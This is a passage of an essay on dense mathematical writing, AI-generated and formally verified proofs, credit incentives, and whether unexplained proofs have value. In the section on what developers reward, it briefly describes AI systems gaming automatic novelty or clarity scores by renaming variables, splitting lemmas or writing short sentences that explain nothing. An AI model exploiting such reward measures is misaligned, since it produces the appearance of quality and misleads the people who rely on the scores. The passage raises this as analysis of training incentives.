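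The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse replied with a harsher verdict, which Coyne quoted in *Rosenhouse on math jargon* (2011). Rosenhouse wrote that a typical abstract loses every mathematician outside the particular research area, usually in the first sentence. He called reading a research paper thoroughly an "almost physically unpleasant experience", and blamed this for slow peer review, because referees keep putting the work off. If he is right, density slows down even the readers whose time it should save. One commenter compared papers to zip files, since referees ask the author to take out details that every reader then has to put back.

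Terse writing can also keep people from using mathematics. Ingrid Daubechies, whose 1988 paper helped establish wavelets, a tool for breaking signals into pieces, says that mathematicians' "extremely terse" style makes their work seem opaque to others. According to Massive Science's *Academia should incentivize mathematicians to make their work more accessible*, her paper explained how to use her results and included a long numerical table. Scientists and engineers adopted the method, which is now used for tasks such as image compression. An engineer later noticed that wavelets were closely connected to a known engineering algorithm, which led to new mathematics. This is one success, and wavelets may have been useful enough to spread anyway, but the table was little burden to specialists who did not need it.

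In *Why Mathematics is Boring* (2024), the mathematical physicist John Baez objects instead to dull writing. He describes starting papers eagerly and having his enthusiasm crushed by pages of bad prose. For a paper on gauge theory, he advises opening with a main problem in the field, such as understanding the solutions of the Yang–Mills equations, rather than declaring that M is a complete Riemannian manifold and G a compact Lie group. Most people would still find his improved opening impenetrable, but a specialist would now know what the paper is for. Baez also complains that mathematicians play down the difficulties they met, so that a clever idea looks unmotivated. He wants much the same thing from an author as Tao does, even though Tao is defending difficult papers.

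Neither complaint requires anyone to give up technical language. Daniel Mathews finds the terse style tolerable for insiders but often brutal for learners, and he would like every mathematical subject to have both short, minimalist texts and gentler ones.

### Do equations cost citations?

In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, the biologists Fawcett and Higginson (2012) tried to measure the drawbacks of technical writing. They took all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, counted the equations per page that were set on their own lines, and looked up how often other scientists had cited each paper by May 2011. The average paper had 0.43 such equations per page. Their analysis allowed for each paper's length and journal.

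| Where the equations were | Who was citing | Citations per extra equation per page |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Everyone | 22% fewer |
| Main text | Everyone | 28% fewer |
| Main text | Non-theoretical papers | 35% fewer |
| Main text | Theoretical papers | No clear change |
| Appendix | Everyone | No clear change |

They classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract used the word "model" in a relevant sense. A check of 200 papers found this method 84.5% accurate. Long articles full of equations got more citations from theoretical papers. A defender of dense writing would predict the overall pattern of no clear loss of citations among specialists and a large loss among outsiders.

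The appendix result does not rule out a substantial citation penalty, because the margin of error ran from 35% fewer citations to 52% more.

Gibbons (2012) offered a rival explanation in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*. Papers with many equations tend to be more theoretical, and most biologists may care less about theory. Citation counts alone cannot separate lack of interest from lack of comprehension. When Gibbons reran the analysis and let the effect differ between journals, citations rose with the density of equations in The American Naturalist, which publishes more theory than the other two journals.

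In *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015) compared equation density with citations in physics, where researchers use mathematics constantly. They took the first 1,000 articles from each of two volumes of Physical Review Letters, from 2005 and 2010, grouped them by equation density, and plotted the average citations. With coarse groups, the averages fell slightly as density rose, but individual papers varied so much that the team saw no significant effect. They argued that the biology data were just as noisy, and pointed to two equation-heavy biology papers with about 300 citations each.

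Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, ran a formal statistical analysis of the same physics data and found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page. The figure was 8% among papers with fewer than 100 citations. They conceded that equation density explains only a small part of the variation in citations between papers. In a 2016 reply, Kollmer's team repeated that the data were too noisy to show a clear trend. Kollmer also told Physics World in *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016) that correlations give no insight into causes.

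The two teams' findings are more compatible than their tone suggests. Even when papers vary enormously, a formal analysis can detect a small average difference that is not visible in a plot. The physics data therefore probably contain a weak negative correlation, but nobody knows whether the equations cause it. Neither team studied pure mathematics, where a paragraph without displayed equations can be as dense as any formula, and a citation may mean only that someone needed the result. Fawcett and Higginson proposed only modest changes, adding more explanation between equations and moving the less essential ones to an appendix.

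### Machine proofs and missing readers

A dense paper works because some readers can fill in the details it omits and can ask its author or a colleague for help when they get stuck. Thurston observed that specialists can often explain to one another in minutes what takes 15 or 20 pages in print.

A long formal proof built from elementary steps is not dense. Each line requires little prior knowledge, but there are too many lines. It resembles the 110-word version of the topology theorem, continued for thousands of pages. Such a proof would do well on Larson's test, since it defines every term, states every claim and supports every claim with an argument. But Larson designed the test to catch writers who hide a lack of content, and this proof's fault is its length. Reading it saves an expert no time, so nobody can defend it as economical.

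Formal proofs can also be short in a way that no training prepares a reader to follow. Lean has commands that search for simplifications automatically, and Aksenov and colleagues note that one such command can generate many references to the library. Topologists who read "by compactness" know how to fill in the steps, but when a person or an AI system writes a simplification command, the computer finds the steps, and a reader of the script may never learn which ones it used.

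AI systems might instead learn to compress mathematics as people do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes that AI agents exploring mathematics should look for developments that nested definitions can shorten, because these are the most likely to be fruitful and explicable. It argues that even agents a billion times faster than people could not handle proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. But the term "compact" saves topologists time only because they all learned it as students. A term that an AI system has just coined saves its first readers no time, and they have to learn it before they can tell whether it was worth learning.

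Human authors have caused this problem too. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers claiming a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, using a theory he had developed alone over nearly twenty years. In 2020 Larson classed the papers as obscure because experts still could not follow the arguments. Experts kept trying because Mochizuki had an excellent record and the problem was important. Mathematicians cannot spend years learning every new vocabulary, especially if AI systems produce new ones every week.

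There may also be no author to ask. Tao reports that the Erdős problems database, a website that collects open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, has dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. In several cases, the submitters said they were not qualified to vouch for the proofs. A reader can question the AI system at any hour, and it could in principle supply the expandable proofs that Shulman wanted. That would be an improvement on most human authors if the answers were good, but Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often covers trivialities at length and the new part too briefly.

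The defence of dense writing also covers a short proof found by an AI system, if the proof uses standard terms and somebody can expand it on request. A computer check strengthens the case for brevity. As Shulman points out, a formal proof means the written paper no longer has to be absolutely rigorous, so the author can leave out routine steps and use the space to explain the idea. A formal proof published without such a paper leaves out that explanation.

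## Why cheap verified proofs might crowd out explanation, and why they might not

The argument that easily produced proofs will crowd out explanation is largely about incentives. Writing a readable paper to go with a formal proof takes time, and mathematicians are more likely to spend that time if they gain something by it. Tao makes this argument in his August 2026 essay, where he also defends the useful friction in human proofs.

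### Solved problems as a stand-in

Tao lists several goals of mathematical research, including solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. In the past, he argues, progress towards one usually brought progress towards the others. Someone solving a hard problem might invent a new technique. Other researchers would take it up, teach it to students and write textbooks about it, and the resulting theory might turn out to be useful elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore leave their other goals unstated and use the number of solved problems as a *proxy*, an easily observed measure that stands in for what people actually want.

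He expects the proxy to fail through Goodhart's law, as Collas says publication counts did once they became targets. A proxy is safe as long as people can raise it only by doing what it stands for. Before AI, anyone who wanted to solve more hard problems had to learn from colleagues and develop techniques. Someone who solves them by buying computing time can raise the count without doing either. Tao (2026) says in *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October lecture, that the proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce, and that blindly pursuing problem-solving alone has now become harmful.

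However, Goodhart's law does not always apply. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), on training AI systems, describes when it does. Suppose a score is the true goal plus some error, and people select whatever scores highest. If very large true values are more common than very large errors, stricter selection keeps helping. If very large errors are more common, a high score eventually provides almost no information about the goal, and in the worst case stricter selection makes the results worse.

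In mathematics, the score might be the fame of the problem someone has solved, and the goal might be how much other people learn from the solution. When only people solved famous problems, few did so without a good idea. If computing power can now solve such problems without one, a high score has become a less reliable sign that people will learn much from the solution. Whether this has happened depends on how much people learn from the theorems that AI systems prove, which we can't determine from a general law.

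### Five stages, and where each backs up

Tao divides problem-solving into five stages and expects work to pile up between them.

| Stage | What comes out of it | What piles up if it is too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Proof generation | A proposed solution | Open problems |
| Verification | A proof known to be correct | Unchecked proofs |
| Exposition | An account that people can read | Checked proofs without a readable write-up |
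| Publication | A result that referees and other mathematicians accept | Readable papers waiting for referees |
| Canonicalization | A natural statement and the right proof, in textbooks and reference works | Published results that nobody has fitted into the theory |

He arrives at the list by starting with a simple goal and correcting its flaws. If mathematicians try only to solve as many problems as possible, they get many wrong solutions. If they also insist on verification, they can end up with a long, correct proof that nobody understands. A readable account helps, but other mathematicians still have to value the result and use it in their own work. Even then, the first proof is rarely the one that students should learn.

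AI systems and proof assistants have already sped up the first two stages in many cases, and Tao expects AI to get better at exposition too. But acceptance depends on editors and referees, who are mostly volunteers and get little credit. Canonicalization is slower still, because a field has to agree on the right definitions and how a result connects to related results. Tao considers it the most valuable stage and the hardest to speed up with AI. He also points out that AI systems learned mathematics from its products, the theories people have rebuilt over centuries.

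Tao calls everything after verification *digestion*, and the pile-up of undigested proofs "proof indigestion". He acknowledges that some of the symptoms existed before modern AI, including a growing literature, longer and more specialized proofs, and a strained refereeing system. So a long queue at a journal doesn't by itself show that AI has changed anything. His analysis covers only problem-solving, though he considers theory-building at least as important and says it needs its own analysis.

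### What a solved conjecture used to guarantee

Bessis thinks that rewarding theorems used to mean rewarding ideas as well. He compares solving a big conjecture to a "cryptographic proof" that the solver had found a new concept. Others could check the proof, and it was very hard to fake.

AI can break this link by drawing on what Bessis calls the Overhang, the results that would follow from connecting ideas already in print. By his estimate, a mathematician reads a few hundred research articles in a career, out of millions. An AI system can train on nearly all of them. While writing up the concept he used to settle the K(π,1) conjecture, Bessis found it was essentially equivalent to a construction from a distant branch of algebra. He thinks a good language model might have found the resemblance early on and proved the theorem before he did. A hiring committee would then have seen the same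 theorem, but nobody would have needed to spend months working out what the concept meant.

The example is consistent with AI proofs containing ideas, since connecting two distant fields is itself an idea, and often a very good one. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas". In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) sees "tremendous ideas" in the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, but also calls the papers atrociously written. A solved conjecture is no longer good evidence that any person has grasped the idea behind it and can pass it on, though it may still be good evidence that there is an idea, if Sahai and Calegari are right.

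Gamburd (2026) makes a similar point about papers in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. Publishing a theorem used to announce the result, identify who had contributed to it and show that they understood it. Nobody had to separate these functions, because only someone who understood a deep theorem could produce it.

Charles-Albert Lehalle, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique, is concerned about the structure of proofs, which used to take so much effort to work out that readers could assume somebody had thought hard about the problem. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026), he describes an author who states a theorem and asks an AI system for any proof that works. Every step may assume more than it needs. For instance, a step that uses only compactness works in every compact space, but adding assumptions would limit it to fewer spaces. The author could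 end up with the weakest possible proof of the theorem "and nobody will know it".

### What developers reward

Developers often train AI systems by letting them make many attempts and reinforcing the ones that earn a reward. In most subjects they have to pay people to judge the attempts, but in formal mathematics a proof assistant can do it at almost no cost. Gamburd points out that nothing in this training favours proofs that people can read.

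Gamburd's argument applies to training against a proof assistant. Developers can also train AI systems on well-written human mathematics and pay experts to rate explanations, but that costs more, and experts are slow. An automatic score for clarity would be cheaper, but the systems would probably learn to exploit it. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) examines ways to measure how much one proof differs from another. Depending on the measure, a system rewarded for novelty could succeed by renaming variables, adding detours, splitting lemmas or replacing a lemma with an equivalent one from another part of the library. None of the measures was safe to use alone. Similarly, if a clarity score favoured short sentences, systems would learn to write short sentences whether or not they explained anything.

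Companies also have commercial reasons to concentrate on solving problems. In his October slides, Tao says the leading laboratories put mathematical problem-solving first because people can check proofs objectively, the work needs no physical experiments, and there is so much good mathematics to train on. A solved problem is also easy to advertise. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, notes that anyone can see that a famous old problem was hard, while even experts may need decades to tell whether a new concept is good.

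Bessis was at first puzzled that investors were putting so much money into AI for pure mathematics, which is a tiny market. Even the million-dollar prize for a famous problem is "peanuts" to a company like Google. He concluded that the pitch was to "solve" mathematics, as AI had earlier beaten people at chess and Go. If he is right about the companies' motives, that would explain why a company might announce a theorem and leave others to explain it.

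### Forty proofs a month

Invented figures can illustrate the backlog that Tao expects. Suppose that 40 checked proofs arrive in a field every month and its experts can digest 10. The backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year. If the experts double their capacity to 20, it still reaches 240. They would have to quadruple their original capacity to stop the backlog from growing.

AI could help with digestion too. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes someone like them about 50% more productive at mathematics overall, even though it can do some tasks in minutes that used to take hours. A 50% gain in digestion would leave a backlog of 300. Dynomight argues that having to understand the mathematics limits how fast anyone can go, but thinks people could go much faster than they do now without giving up understanding.

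A backlog of undigested proofs would not by itself mean that results had crowded out explanation. Suppose that before AI, eight proofs arrived each month and experts digested all of them. Now 40 arrive each month, and the experts digest 10 and can choose the best ones. The field understands more than it used to, even though the backlog keeps growing. Explanation suffers only if people stop explaining proofs or spend their time on the wrong ones.

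Whether mathematicians stop digesting proofs depends on whether they get credit for producing proofs or for digesting them. Suppose the field has 20 mathematicians, and each can spend a month either using AI to produce four checked proofs or digesting one.

| Producing proofs | Digesting proofs | New proofs a month | Digested a month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 660 |
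| 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 360 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

When five people move from digesting proofs to producing them, the field digests half as many. This is crowding out in the strict sense, and it can happen even if everyone would rather understand mathematics than accumulate theorems. The example is too simple, because it ignores proofs produced by companies outside the field, which mathematicians cannot stop by changing jobs, and treats all proofs as equally worth digesting.

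Mathematicians have been rewarded more for proving a result first than for explaining it. Marcus Zibrowius, a mathematician in Düsseldorf, thinks that AI companies have merely taken to its extreme an existing culture in which being first is what counts. In *Disgusted by AI?* (2026), he writes that explaining a proof might earn applause or a compliment. Bessis describes how this can leave work undone. He says that after the company Math Inc announced the first formalization of a theorem of Fields Medal calibre, there was no social reward left for making its code reusable by others.

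Several mathematicians have proposed changing what earns credit. Tao wants less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization, which would favour the lower rows of the table. Andrew Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn who opposes the use of generative AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026). Ng would redefine a mathematician as someone who tries to understand how people understand mathematics, and would change how mathematicians earn credit to match.

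*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes giving mathematicians credit only for the parts of a paper that standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or organizing a theory. Work that the tools could reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person had done it by hand. Mathematicians would then have little reason to produce routine proofs. But if AI systems became good at explaining, the rule would exclude explanations too, and a person who wrote a clear account of somebody else's theorem might get no credit.

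### If explanation becomes the scarce skill

Explanation could also become more prestigious if theorems become easy to prove. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that most theorems have no direct practical use and matter because people value them. He compares proofs to gold. If someone discovered at noon how to make gold by alchemy and its price collapsed by dinner, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating. If proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians can decide to value something else.

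Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, gives a historical reason to expect such a change. Hardy wrote that mathematicians were makers of patterns, and that the beauty of an idea mattered more than rigour. Yet he and Littlewood spent years supplying proofs for claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by intuition. Gangloff suggests that proof dominated mathematics because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale. Once machines can check them, people again have to decide whose intuitions to trust and which ideas are worth the work. Gangloff expects value to move towards kinds of invention that AI systems cannot yet perform, such as recognizing that an everyday practice could become a mathematical object, as Alan Turing did with a human clerk's rule-following.

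Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the two replies to the Fields medallists that Proofs and Prompts published, also thinks AI will make mathematicians confront what is worth understanding. He recalls that finding longitude once attracted enormous effort and rewards, while satellite navigation now does it for anyone, and nobody regrets the convenience. But the comparison also suggests a less hopeful outcome, because once devices could tell people where they were, most had no reason to learn how to work it out, and explaining it did not become a prestigious career.

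Scarcity creates prestige only when people want the scarce thing and are willing to reward it. Good refereeing has long been scarce, and mathematics depends on it, yet Tao says mathematicians regard it as less prestigious than proving theorems. Apoorva Panidapu, a student at Stanford, heard much optimism about exposition but found that jobs, prizes and grants still went to people who proved hard results. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, she writes that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested giving more prestige to books about insights that many solutions share. She thought the suggestion was well intentioned but saw no incentives in place to support it.

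It would also be hard for committees to recognize a good explanation or concept. Goedecke illustrates this with an invented concept, the "Goedecke set" of all whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime, such as 12, because 1 + 2 = 3. The definition is clear and the concept is probably worthless, but it can take years to find out whether a new concept is worth having. Committees like theorems partly because they can judge them sooner.

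Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, argues in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that new "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned. A motivated explanation shows how someone could have thought of the idea. According to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»*, it also explains why the theorem was worth stating and how it relates to the mathematics around it. Sanderson would like mathematicians to treat open problems of exposition as seriously as open conjectures, and to count good textbooks when hiring. He admits that this goal is vaguer than finding proofs. If it became a target, people could game it too, perhaps by writing fluent stories of discoveries that never happened.

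Still, mathematicians control their own hiring, journals and training, and Calegari thinks they should focus their efforts there rather than on the companies. Braverman adds that a community can judge mathematics credibly only if many of its members do mathematics. If so, departments would still need to train people to prove theorems even if prestige shifted to judging mathematics, because that training is how people would learn to judge it.

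### If AI learns to explain

In the other reply on Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without mastering the rest of the work. If AI learns to explain, the backlog might shrink without any change in what mathematicians reward. In the invented example, AI systems that helped experts digest 40 proofs a month would stop the backlog from growing.

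Some evidence already supports him. Tao describes the second batch of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with no solutions posted online. Experts judged four systems' answers on correctness and quality of exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This result counts only the best of the four answers to each problem, and a paper that satisfies a referee may still teach its readers little. But the systems were public models from May 2026, and AI has improved since.

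The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, thinks AI models may struggle to develop a sense for promising approaches because the published proofs they learn from leave out the dead ends and hide how their authors thought. This omission could also affect explanation, since tidied proofs don't answer Sanderson's question of how anyone would have thought of an idea. Developers could perhaps supply the missing material with recorded seminars, rough drafts or conversations between mathematicians, if people were willing to share them.

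A better reward would test readers instead of the text. Developers could give students an explanation and then ask them to adapt the proof to a new problem, which is close to Avigad's test of understanding. This test would be harder for a system to game than a readability score. But it would be slow and expensive, and a company that mainly wanted to announce theorems would have little reason to pay for it.

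The two hopeful predictions also conflict. If AI explains mathematics well, explanation will not be scarce, and people who hoped to build careers on it may find that it has lost much of its value too. People would understand more mathematics, but human explainers might have no more prestige than before. The scarce resource might then be judgment about which questions to ask, as Braverman expects, or the time people have to learn the answers.

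### What referees could do instead of checking

Proof assistants might also help mathematicians value ideas by taking over the checking of proofs. Lehalle quotes a 2018 talk in which André Joyal imagined authors submitting a paper with a computer verification. Referees could then decide whether the result was interesting instead of checking the proof, which Joyal thought a better use of their time. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes a related argument about science in general. It says earlier accounts of how bad incentives degrade research treated reviewers' limited capacity to check claims as fixed, and argues that the decline need not happen if AI makes checking easier.

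Referees who did not have to check every line of a proof would have more time to discuss how to make the mathematics useful to readers. Two of Lehalle's own papers led to such discussions. Nobody questioned the proofs. The main argument over one paper was whether to split the theory and its application into two papers, and the main argument over the other was whether to present the reasoning in the language of probability or of differential equations.

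Greiffenhagen found that top journals already ask an expert whether a result is important before anyone checks it, so verification would mostly save work on papers that had passed that stage. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement meant what the author claimed. Journals also get more submissions when proofs are easier to produce, and referees may spend the time they save on one paper reviewing the next. Lehalle adds that plausible proofs are now so easy to get that readers find it harder to judge quickly whether a paper is worth their attention.

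### Telling the predictions apart

The prediction that results will crowd out explanation assumes that credit stays with whoever proves a theorem first, and that mathematicians still take a long time to understand new proofs. The prediction that prestige will move to explanation assumes that mathematicians can agree on what a good explanation is, that employers will pay for it, and that AI does not supply it more cheaply. AI could solve the problem by explaining its own proofs, but only if developers find a training reward for clarity that is hard to exploit, or if AI systems become better at explaining as they improve in general.

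A useful test would need to look at both understanding and careers. Researchers could sample theorems that AI systems proved two years earlier and ask specialists who had no part in the work to explain the proofs and adapt them to new problems. They could also check whether departments had begun to hire people mainly for explaining theorems proved by other people or by machines.

If few specialists could explain the proofs, but they were better at explaining human proofs of the same age, and hiring had not changed, that would strongly support the fear of crowding out. Without the difference between AI and human proofs, the support would be weaker. If specialists could explain the proofs and departments were hiring explainers, prestige would probably have shifted as Braverman and Sanderson hope. If specialists had learned the proofs mainly from AI explanations and hiring had not changed, Doğan's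 question would have been a good one. Hiring records alone could not distinguish the first outcome from the third, because hiring would be unchanged in both.

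## Whether a proof that nobody understands is worth having

People who worry about a backlog of proofs that nobody yet understands assume that such a proof is worth much less than one people understand. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used computers to prove the four-color theorem. According to the theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match.

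### What the computers checked

Mathematicians redraw the map as a graph, with a dot for each region and a line between the dots of any two neighbors. They suppose that some map needs a fifth color and take the smallest such map. Because it is the smallest, four colors are enough once they remove a dot. If they can always put the dot back without using a fifth color, no map needs one.

Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recounts how Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879. Some dot always has at most five neighbors. If it has three or fewer, a color is free. Suppose it has four, colored red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Start at the red neighbor and follow every path that alternates between red and blue. If no path reaches the blue neighbor, swap the two colors along all of them, and red becomes free. If one does reach it, that path and the missing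 dot form a loop that separates the green neighbor from the yellow one. A path alternating between green and yellow can't cross the loop, so swapping those colors on the green neighbor's side of the loop makes green free.

For a dot with five neighbors, Kempe needed two swaps. Eleven years later Percy Heawood noticed that they could interfere with each other.

Appel and Haken replaced the case that had defeated Kempe with a list of 1,482 larger arrangements of dots, called configurations. They had to show that every smallest counterexample would contain at least one of these configurations, and that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. Computers at the University of Illinois checked the second claim, which would have taken far too long by hand.

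For the first job they used a technique called discharging. They added lines until every face of the graph was a triangle, and gave each dot a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbors. These charges always add up to 12. They then moved charge between nearby dots according to fixed rules, which left the total unchanged. If the rules would leave no positive charge anywhere in a graph with none of the listed configurations, its total could not be 12, so no such graph exists. Appel and Haken needed 487 rules. Showing that the rules work takes up most of their proof, and according to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), apparently nobody has fully and independently checked that part.

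### A proof that nobody could survey

Ellen Gethner, a mathematician at the University of Colorado, Denver, told Quanta that some early critics distrusted the computer and asked what would happen if a power surge made it miss the one bad configuration.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different objection in 1979. Mathematicians had assumed that a person can survey a proof, going through it from beginning to end and seeing that it works. Nobody could do this with the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed the meaning of "proof" to include something like an experiment. The idea of surveyability came from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Wittgenstein required people to be able to reproduce a proof and recognize it as the same proof, but did not require it to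 be short or easy. Secco and Pereira (2017) argue that some of the supposed problems disappear if philosophers apply Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments differently.

Tymoczko was right that nobody could read the computer's work. But if nobody outside the team ever fully checked the 487 rules, the rest of the proof was also hard to survey, and readers had to take much of it on trust. The computer therefore probably did not introduce a wholly new kind of trust into mathematics, although it greatly increased the amount of trust required.

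Mathematicians came to accept the theorem. In 1997 another team found a simpler computer proof with 633 configurations, which the community accepted immediately. Yet Robin Thomas, a member of that team, described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*. By 2008 Georges Gonthier had checked a complete proof with the proof assistant Coq. In March 2026 Carsten Thomassen and five colleagues posted a further computer proof, with 8,202 configurations, and Thomassen told Quanta that he still wants one that does not need a computer. Thurston thought the controversy came from people's desire to understand the theorem, not from doubt about its truth. Gethner's recollection suggests that some people did have doubts, but the desire for an explanation has outlasted them.

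Mathematicians also learned from these proofs even though nobody could follow every case. The 1997 proof came with a method for coloring a graph of n dots in about n² steps. The 2026 proof reduces this to about n log n. For a million dots, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Its authors are now applying their techniques to graphs on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. They can do this because they designed the argument and understand its plan. Mathematicians may learn less from an AI-generated proof if nobody understands its plan.

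### Proof as a message

Computer scientists were having a similar argument about programs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the idea that programmers should formally prove that their software works. They began with how mathematicians come to believe theorems. They wrote that a proof is a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, writes it up if the colleague is interested, and sends it to referees. Readers restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. If it survives this, people gradually come to trust it.

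They argued mainly that confidence in a proof comes from this social process, and that a long formal verification can't go through it because nobody can bear to read one. They concluded that people must either believe a verification blindly or not believe it at all.

One of the examples De Millo and colleagues give weakens their argument. An American team and a Japanese team of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, both full of complicated calculation, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third team's proof then supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues took this as evidence that a proof alone does little to raise confidence. But expert readers had every reason to find an error here and failed, and a reliable mechanical check might have found it.

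The first premise was a fair description of mathematics in 1979, when there were few other ways to check a proof, but it does not follow that confidence can come only from readers. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a complex real-life program. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor. He later wrote that their paper contained excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions about verification, partly because it addressed only the most naive version of the idea.

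### An oracle that answers every question

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. In Enayat's description, a mathematician types in a problem and immediately receives "true" or "false". Logicians know that no such machine can exist, but Rav wanted to find out what people would lose if it did. If proofs existed only to establish truth, nobody would need them any more, and mathematicians could spend their time inventing conjectures for the machine to settle.

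Rav thought this would be a disaster. He argued that mathematicians invent methods and concepts while trying to prove things, and that the proofs preserve those inventions for others. Without the search for proofs, much of mathematics would not exist. He also objected that a person formalizing an argument manipulates symbols instead of thinking about its subject, such as groups or surfaces. In a 1930 passage that Gamburd quotes, Hermann Weyl similarly complained that formalization made mathematics a game played with signs instead of knowledge gained through insight.

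The thought experiment is a good argument that mathematicians want more than truth, but it is less convincing as a prediction of disaster, because they could use the oracle to look for proofs. Someone planning a long argument could ask whether each intermediate claim was true before spending a year on it. Someone who knew nothing about map coloring could ask whether five colors are always enough, then four, then three, and would quickly have the right conjecture to try to explain. The loss that Rav feared would occur only if people stopped wanting explanations once they had answers, and half a century of work on the four-color theorem suggests that at least some would still want them.

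Enayat points out that AI systems already do more than Rav's machine, since they can supply proofs and suggest lemmas and analogies. Mathematicians may so learn new methods from them. But Enayat thinks checked proofs are more likely to multiply faster than people can understand them.

### Correctness and value

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have *epistemic value*, by which they mean that it can do what mathematicians need proofs to do. They say that even a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, perhaps because it concerns a structure unconnected with the rest of mathematics, or may fail to help anyone understand the structures it is about. They conclude that merely generating correct proofs does not contribute to mathematics.

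This part of Weatherall and Wolfson's argument is hard to deny, but largely because of how they define a proof. If a proof must help people understand, one that nobody understands automatically falls short. A critic who thinks that establishing the truth is enough would reject the definition. Weatherall and Wolfson allow that one could value knowing that a theorem is true, even without a digestible proof, because mathematicians can use it to prove other things.

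Their argument that correctness is not necessary relies partly on productive mistakes. Poincaré's founding paper on topology was full of errors. He later claimed, wrongly, that any three-dimensional space that passes a certain algebraic test must be a sphere. His own counterexample led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and work stemming from the conjecture won several Fields Medals. Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem also failed, but his color swaps are still central to proofs of the theorem.

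One could object that Poincaré's and Kempe's arguments were not proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson anticipate this and accept that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments to justify their beliefs. Their examples therefore show that an incorrect argument can be very valuable, a weaker conclusion than the original slogan. In addition, the mistakes were useful because somebody found them. If Heawood had not noticed the gap, mathematicians would have gone on believing that Kempe had settled the question.

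An anonymous reviewer asked Weatherall and Wolfson whether a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would be worth more than a proof that a lone genius never shares. They agreed that it would, but only if it stimulated mathematicians to think, as other people's work does. A human paper that nobody reads is just as useless by that standard, so the argument gives no reason to value AI proofs less than human ones that have the same effect on readers.

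### Believing without taking anyone's word

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, responded in December 2026 to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves.
2. They can do that only if the proof is intelligible and mathematicians can share its ideas.
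3. So an argument that only a machine can check cannot do what a proof is for.

De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians trust one another in practice, and that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. The argument therefore depends heavily on the words "in principle". A person with unlimited time could also check a formal proof, since every step is elementary. In practice, nobody has enough time to check some human proofs completely. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sergiu Klainerman says that the proof he and his colleagues wrote of the stability of black holes takes up well over two thousand pages in many technical papers.

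A more practical requirement would be that experts, working together, can follow the proof in a reasonable time. Intelligibility would then be a matter of degree and could change over time. If specialists spent six months working out a machine's argument, the same file would become a proof at the end of those six months. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that the specialists' explanation is the proof and the file never was. This is consistent, but it leaves open what to call the file, which gave people good reason to believe the theorem even before the specialists explained it.

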